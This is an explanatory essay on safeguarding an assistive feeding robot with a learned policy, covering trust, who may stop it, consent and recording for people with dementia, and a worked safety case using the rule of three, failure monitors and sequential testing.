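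People can also trust a robot they have good reason to doubt. In an experiment published in 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke in a building where a robot was guiding visitors. All 26 participants followed the robot, even though half of them had just seen it lose its way. Following a robot down a corridor is different from being fed by one, and the participants had little time to think. Still, the result suggests that a few visible mistakes would not be enough to make a user or caregiver watch more closely.

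Too little trust is also dangerous. If the robot stops at every third bite of a meal for no reason, the user will learn to dismiss its alarms, including real ones. A company could test its remote operators' attention by inserting recorded incidents into their video and measuring how quickly they respond. Airport security does something similar by occasionally showing screeners an artificial image of a weapon. Such tests would be unkind to users and impractical for relatives.

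### Who should hold the stop control

Many disabled people want the final say over a machine that touches them. They know what hurts, and some have had years of carers feeding or moving them at the wrong pace. Disability advocates use the term "dignity of risk" for a disabled adult's equal right to accept some danger in order to live independently. Jonathan Ko, who has quadriplegia and helped design the Washington feeding robot, steered the fork to his mouth himself when he distrusted the robot's face detector. A remote employee who overruled him would have known less about the situation.

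There are also strong arguments for letting a caregiver or the company overrule the user. Someone who is choking or having a seizure cannot press a button, and a person with dementia may not understand what the robot is about to do. Robots in a fleet may also run different versions of a policy, and only the company can discover that one version is hurting people in several homes and withdraw it.

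A company's power to stop the robot could leave a user without food because of a network fault, a mistaken alarm or an unpaid subscription. Remote access also gives an intruder a way in. TechRadar raises the possibility of someone ransacking a home by remote control, and an intruder who took over a feeding arm could do far more serious harm by injuring the user.

Much of this dispute concerns three powers that a designer can separate: stopping a movement, restarting it and steering the robot. The user, the caregiver and a remote operator should all be able to stop the robot, provided that each stop triggers the safe response for the task, such as withdrawing the fork or lowering the person onto the bed. A mistaken stop would then only delay the task. Restarting and steering should normally need the user's agreement. The company could block a faulty policy from starting a new task, but it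 should have to warn the user first and make sure someone can provide the care instead.

A caregiver may want the robot to carry on against the user's wishes, for example to finish washing someone who has dementia and is pushing the sponge away. A human aide can pause, talk, try again later or judge that the washing can't wait, but a robot that continues is holding or handling a person by force, on the instruction of someone who may not be in the room. A refusal should therefore end the contact, whatever the user's diagnosis, and a person should take over by hand if the care is urgent.

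### Dementia, consent and recording

Dementia also complicates consent. Brian Marquis can answer yes or no when Robbie offers him exercise, but agreeing to exercise does not mean he consents to being filmed. A person's ability to decide can vary with the time of day and the question. English law therefore treats mental capacity as specific to a decision and a time, so someone who cannot weigh up a data policy may still be able to refuse a spoonful of soup.

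It makes sense to ask about supervision early, while the person can still discuss who may watch, in which rooms and for what purpose. If a relative or legal representative later has to decide, they should keep checking how the person reacts. Someone who covers the camera or leaves the room whenever the robot enters has expressed a view, even if they no longer remember the agreement.

Remote operation can also mislead people with dementia about who is present. They may take the operator's voice for the robot's, or believe they are alone while a stranger is watching. The Robot Report's opinion piece argues that 1X would have to be open about when someone is controlling the robot remotely. NEO has lights around its ears that show its status, but a person with dementia may not remember what they mean. A spoken announcement at the start of each session, including the operator's name, would be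 clearer.

Less watching would mean less intrusion. If a robot calls three times an hour for a minute, and the operator also receives the 30 seconds before each call, the camera sends out

3 × 1.5 min = 4.5 minutes of video per hour,

or 7.5% of the time, whereas a constantly watching operator would receive all of it. False alarms therefore cost privacy as well as time, since each one opens the camera to a stranger for no reason.

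Keeping recordings for training also raises a privacy problem. Liu and colleagues found that Sirius could discard most of its recordings and still learn as well or better if it kept the runs with the most interventions. This is efficient for tasks with gears and coffee pods, but in a home those runs would be the spills, spasms and frightened refusals that people would least like a company to keep.

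Investigators need some record after an injury. The robot could store forces, positions, commands and alarms for every task, which reveal much less than video. It could overwrite its video every minute or so unless someone stops the robot or a force limit trips. The household should be able to see what was kept and decide separately whether the company may use it for training. Visitors and paid aides also appear in the video, and the person who bought the robot cannot consent for them.

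## A worked safety case for a feeding robot with a learned policy

A company that wants to sell a feeding robot has to explain how its force limits, monitors, stops and supervisors together keep users safe. It can do this in a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A case written for adults who can turn their heads away therefore does not support selling the same robot to people who cannot.

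Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top divided into narrower claims until each rests on a test, a calculation or an inspection. A reader can then look for the weakest branch. But the people who draw the tree usually work for the maker and may collect only evidence that supports the main claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore includes a template for "defeaters", which are doubts that engineers write into the case themselves.

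### How AMLAS deals with a learned component

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. For a feeding policy, its six stages would look like this:

1. Scoping: engineers work out which of the robot's safety requirements depend on the policy.
2. Safety requirements: they turn these into properties they can measure, such as the distance between the fork and the centre of the mouth.
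3. Data management: they collect separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
4. Model learning: developers train the policy and record the reasons for their design choices.
5. Model verification: people independent of the developers test the policy on data that the developers have never had.
6. Model deployment: engineers install the policy in the robot, test the whole system, and monitor whether the assumptions made earlier still hold.

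Each stage ends with a written piece of the argument. In the third stage, engineers must also justify why they consider the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting acute kidney failure that was trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male. A feeding policy trained only on healthy laboratory members would have a similar gap.

AMLAS takes the robot's overall safety requirements as given and leaves their justification to the safety case for the whole system. If the company sets a force limit that is too high for an elderly person's gums, the policy can pass all six stages and the robot can still injure someone.

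The method also fits a cloned policy imperfectly. It focuses mainly on supervised learning from recorded data, which includes behaviour cloning, but most of its examples are classifiers. A policy that makes only small errors on recorded data can still fail during a bite, because its errors can compound as the arm moves. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, met the same problem with policies trained by trial and error. They replaced the fixed datasets with plans for trials in which the policy acts, and a cloned feeding policy needs such trials too.

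Their worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The developers ran 1,000 random trials and considered all three requirements met. A separate team then ran 500 more random trials, which gave similar results, and 250 trials that began close to the obstacle.

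| Measure | Developers' random trials | Separate team's random trials | Trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle missed two of its three requirements near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage. The shortfall in completed missions over 250 trials could be due to chance, but time in unsafe zones rose by half. For a feeding arm, the equivalent would be trials that begin with the fork already near the lips and the head at an awkward angle.

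The developers' passing result was also weaker than it looked. With 1,000 trials, a measured rate of 60.2% could come from a true rate of 58%. Some missions could also have taken 20 steps or more, even though the average was 15.9.

Published safety cases show how much work AMLAS involves. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for a car's emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians, and notes that the method produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. Imrie and colleagues describe another, for a small research car, whose developers applied three of the six AMLAS stages to an existing policy. Both cases concern vehicles, which can do their job without touching a person.

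### A small case for a feeding arm

This example uses a hypothetical robot arm clamped to a wheelchair. The arm carries bite-sized solid food from the plate to the mouth, using a policy trained by behavior cloning and then frozen. A separate controller limits force, speed and workspace, and withdraws the fork after an alarm. The user is an adult who eats 90 bites a day and can turn their head, press a switch and swallow safely. A caregiver stays within earshot.

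The main claim is that, under these conditions, the arm will injure its user less than once in ten years. The figure is only illustrative. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving acceptable risk from an existing system, from standards or from the people affected. A company could start by measuring how often human caregivers hurt the people they feed.

| Hazard | Requirement | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
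|---|---|---|---|
| The fork presses into the lip, gum or palate | The controller keeps the force below 4 N | Tests on a dummy head with force sensors; regular checks with a known weight | The limit comes from healthy adults' skin, not from the inside of the mouth |
| The fork hits an eye | The fork stays below the nose and moves slowly near the face | Trials with glasses, caps, glare and deliberately wrong face positions | The robot needs a learned face detector to locate the nose |
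| The user coughs or bites down on the fork | The fork yields, then withdraws once the teeth release it | Stops started at random moments on the dummy | A dummy does not cough or bite as a person does |
| The user chokes | Each bite waits for the user's signal; the caregiver can respond | Checks of food size; practice alarms for the caregiver | No sensor detects silent choking |
| The force sensor or stop button fails | The arm tests both before each meal and stops if either fails later | Engineers disconnect parts and freeze the computer on purpose | Some faults may not have occurred to the engineers |

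The company could run 10,000 trials on the dummy without learning how much force an old person's palate can take. It would do better to replace the metal fork with a soft, blunt spoon, which would reduce the pressure at any given force and make an eye injury less likely. The claim would then depend less on the uncertain force limit.

Hawkins and colleagues note that engineers can have less to show about the learned component when components without machine learning provide protection. If the force limiter works, the policy can miss the mouth fairly often without hurting anyone. The limiter helps with the first hazard but does much less to protect the eye. The workspace limit is simple, but it protects the eye only if the face detector has located the face correctly. The detector is therefore part of the protection and needs its own safety requirements, data and independent tests.

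### What harm-free bites can prove

The simplest evidence for the main claim would be a long series of bites without an injury. If the chance of injury is *p* for every bite, the chance of *n* bites in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

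The event log from the Washington team's campus study by Nanavati and colleagues records no injuries in 137 bites, although the paper does not explicitly state that none occurred. The upper bound is therefore 3/137, or about 2.2% per bite. At 90 bites a day, the record alone cannot rule out a rate of about two injuries a day. The true rate was very probably far lower, but the evidence for that is the arm's low speed and force limits, not the number of bites.

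The 2.2% bound is optimistic because the team repaired and changed the system twice during the study. Users ate 15 bites with the first version, 69 with the second and 53 with the last. The bound for the last version alone is 5.7%. The arm also followed planned paths, so the bites are even weaker evidence about a cloned policy.

The rule assumes that bites are independent, but 137 bites from six people are not like 137 bites from 137 people. Suppose that some users have a trait, such as a strong bite reflex, that makes the robot injure them sooner or later. If none of six users has the trait, the share of users who have it could still be as high as

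1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%.

More bites with the same six people would not lower that figure. The company would have to recruit more people, and more varied ones.

For a user who eats 90 bites a day, a year comes to 32,850 bites. The rule of three then gives the amount of harm-free testing that each claim needs:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Testing without a single harmful event |
|---|---|
| Less than one injury per user-year | About 98,600 bites, or three user-years |
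| Less than one injury in ten user-years | About 986,000 bites, or 30 user-years |
| Less than one dangerous failure per million hours | About three million hours |

One injury during the test would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. A test planned from the start to allow for one injury would need about 156,000 bites to support the claim in the first row.

The last row corresponds to the highest failure rate that performance level d allows for a safety function. Three million hours is 342 years of continuous running. At 70 seconds per bite, the median for two of the Washington users, each arm would work about an hour and three-quarters a day, so 4,700 arms would need a year to reach the total. The company cannot calculate a learned policy's failure rate from its parts, as it could for a relay, so it needs another way to divide the claim into pieces it can test.

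### What a monitor adds

One way is to follow the steps that lead to an injury. The rates below are made up for illustration. Suppose that the policy fails on 5% of bites, that 2% of those failures could injure the user, and that the monitor misses 10% of the dangerous ones. The chance of an injury is then

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000 bites. Over 32,850 bites, this comes to about 3.3 injuries a year, compared with 33 without the monitor. The monitor prevents nine injuries out of ten, yet the arm is still far from the claim of less than one in ten years.

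To meet that claim by improving the monitor alone, the company would have to cut the miss rate from 10% to about 0.3%. By the rule of three, engineers could demonstrate this rate if the monitor detected every one of about 1,000 staged dangerous failures. They could use a dummy and, for example, shift the target from the mouth to the cheek. Testing the same claim on ordinary bites would take 986,000 of them, about 1,000 times as many, because only one ordinary bite in 1,000 contains a dangerous failure.

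This saving depends on the staged failures resembling real ones, and the company needs separate evidence that dangerous failures occur in no more than 1 in 1,000 bites. If it supports each of these two rates with 95% confidence, its confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%.

An alarm also protects the user only if the arm then withdraws safely. Suppose that 1% of withdrawals fail, which is about the most that 299 successful test stops can rule out. With the improved monitor, the share of dangerous failures that still injure the user is

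0.003 + 0.997 × 0.01 ≈ 0.013.

This gives about 0.43 injuries a year, more than four times the target. Most of the remaining risk comes from the withdrawal, so improving the monitor further would hardly help.

### When the policy and the monitor fail together

The 10% miss rate has to apply to the failures that can injure someone. A test that counts every task failure, as most published tests of failure detectors do, can hide a much worse result. In the example, only 2% of failures are dangerous. If the monitor missed all of those and about 8.2% of the harmless ones, its overall miss rate would be

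0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 8.2% ≈ 10%.

The monitor would have the same published score but prevent no injuries at all, and the user could expect 33 a year.

The monitor could miss the policy's errors if both rely on the same information. The Washington robot's face detector once mistook a reflection on the user's forehead for a face. If a policy aimed the fork at such a reflection, a monitor that used the same camera and a similar network could classify the fork as on course. Training both on the same recordings creates a similar risk, because neither learns from situations missing from the recordings.

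The next table varies only how often the two fail together. As before, the rates are illustrative.

| Assumption | Dangerous failures missed | Injuries per year |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses 10% in all conditions | 10% | 3.3 |
| 30% of dangerous failures happen in glare, where the monitor misses 80% | 31% | 10 |
| The monitor misses exactly the inputs that make the policy dangerous | 100% | 33 |

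In the middle row, tests in a well-lit laboratory would still show a miss rate of 10%. The company would discover the problem only by finding the conditions that make the policy dangerous and testing the monitor in them. The safety case should include "the monitor and the policy fail independently" as a separate claim, with glare, steam and unusual faces among that claim's defeaters.

Adding a second monitor has the same limitation. Two monitors that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their misses were independent. If a tenth of each monitor's misses had a common cause and the rest were independent, they would together miss about 1.8%. Monitors that use different physical signals are less likely to share misses, which is a good reason to pair a camera with a force sensor. But the force sensor responds only after contact, so it adds little protection for the eye.

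### When to stop testing

Robot tests are slow, and engineers want to stop when the result looks clear or add trials when it does not. In statistics, a stopping rule determines when a series of tests may end. If engineers do not fix this rule in advance, extra trials can make a dangerous robot more likely to pass.

Suppose the company wants to show that the fork exceeds 4 N in fewer than 1% of approaches to the dummy. It can run 299 approaches and pass the robot if none exceeds the limit, or run 473 and pass it if at most one does. A robot with a true rate of 1% would pass either test slightly less than 5% of the time. But if the company starts with 299 approaches, sees one exceed the limit and only then decides to continue to 473, that robot's chance of passing rises to 7.6%. If the company kept running fresh series of 299 until one was clean, the robot would have a better than even chance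 of passing within 14 series.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test called STEP that allows researchers to check the results after every trial. It compares two policies, such as an old version and a new one:

1. The researchers choose the largest number of trials they are willing to run and an acceptable chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better, such as 5%.
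2. STEP spreads this chance evenly over the planned trials. With a maximum of 500, each trial may add 0.01 percentage points.
3. A computer works out in advance which combinations of successes would be unlikely enough, at each point, if the new policy were no better.
4. After each pair of trials, the researchers look up the current counts. They stop if the counts are on the list for either policy, and otherwise continue up to the maximum.

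The number of trials needed depends strongly on the size of the difference. The range in the first two rows comes from planning for a maximum of 50, 200 or 500 trials.

| Comparison on a real robot | Success rates | Trials per policy or condition before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after shorter or longer training | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Wiping up a spill, in an unfamiliar or familiar scene | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
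| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two different policies | 68% and 76% | Undecided after 100 |

For the carrot, Snyder and colleagues calculate that researchers would have to plan for up to 500 trials if the measured rates were the true ones. They warn that an undecided test does not show that the policies are equally good. A care-robot maker could easily imply that it does by reporting "no significant difference in safety" after a few dozen bites.

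STEP needs independent trials with a yes-or-no outcome. The company could replace "the food arrived" with "the force stayed below 4 N" without changing the mathematics. The method is of little use for injuries, because neither policy should cause any in a test of reasonable size. A study with people must also stop at the first injury. Stopping then cannot help a dangerous robot pass, because a study that ends with an injury does not give the company a clean record to report.

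### Retraining reopens the case

A company will want to retrain its policy as it collects data from more meals. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, and Gao and colleagues write that new parameters need validation before release. If the FDA has authorised a plan for these changes, the company doesn't need to make a new submission, but it must still run the tests in the plan.

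A better success rate does not make these tests unnecessary. Suppose retraining cuts the policy's failures from 5% of bites to 3%, but the new policy moves more boldly, so 5% of its failures could injure someone instead of 2%. If the monitor still misses 10%, the chance of injury is

0.03 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00015.

The user now gets more food but suffers about 4.9 injuries a year instead of 3.3. A comparison of success rates would favour the new policy. Even that comparison would take about 1,200 bites per policy in an ordinary fixed-size test, because 95% and 97% are close.

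Updating the policy may also change how well the monitor works, even if the monitor's software stays the same. A failure detector calibrated on the old policy's runs may raise more false alarms or miss more failures with the new one, and its guarantee on false alarms no longer applies.

Much of the safety case can still hold with a new policy if the company has kept the safety functions outside the policy. A known weight on the force sensor still gives the same reading, and the controller still cuts the speed near the face. The engineers can keep this evidence as long as it never relied on how the old policy moved. They would have to repeat the stopping tests, for example, if the new policy moves the fork into the mouth at a different angle, because the fork's path out would also change.

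Developers cannot always reuse the verification data either. Once they have studied the failures in it and retrained the policy to avoid them, a good result on the same data shows only that they fixed those cases. Hawkins and colleagues withhold verification data from the developers for this reason. A company that frequently updates its policy therefore needs a steady supply of new test conditions.

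Bites served to customers accumulate much faster than bites in a laboratory, but they come from the people whom a bad update would injure. The count also restarts at zero with each version. With monthly updates, one user takes about 2,700 bites per version. The bites alone would support the ten-year claim only after 365 users had gone a full month without an injury, and by then the company would be releasing the next version.
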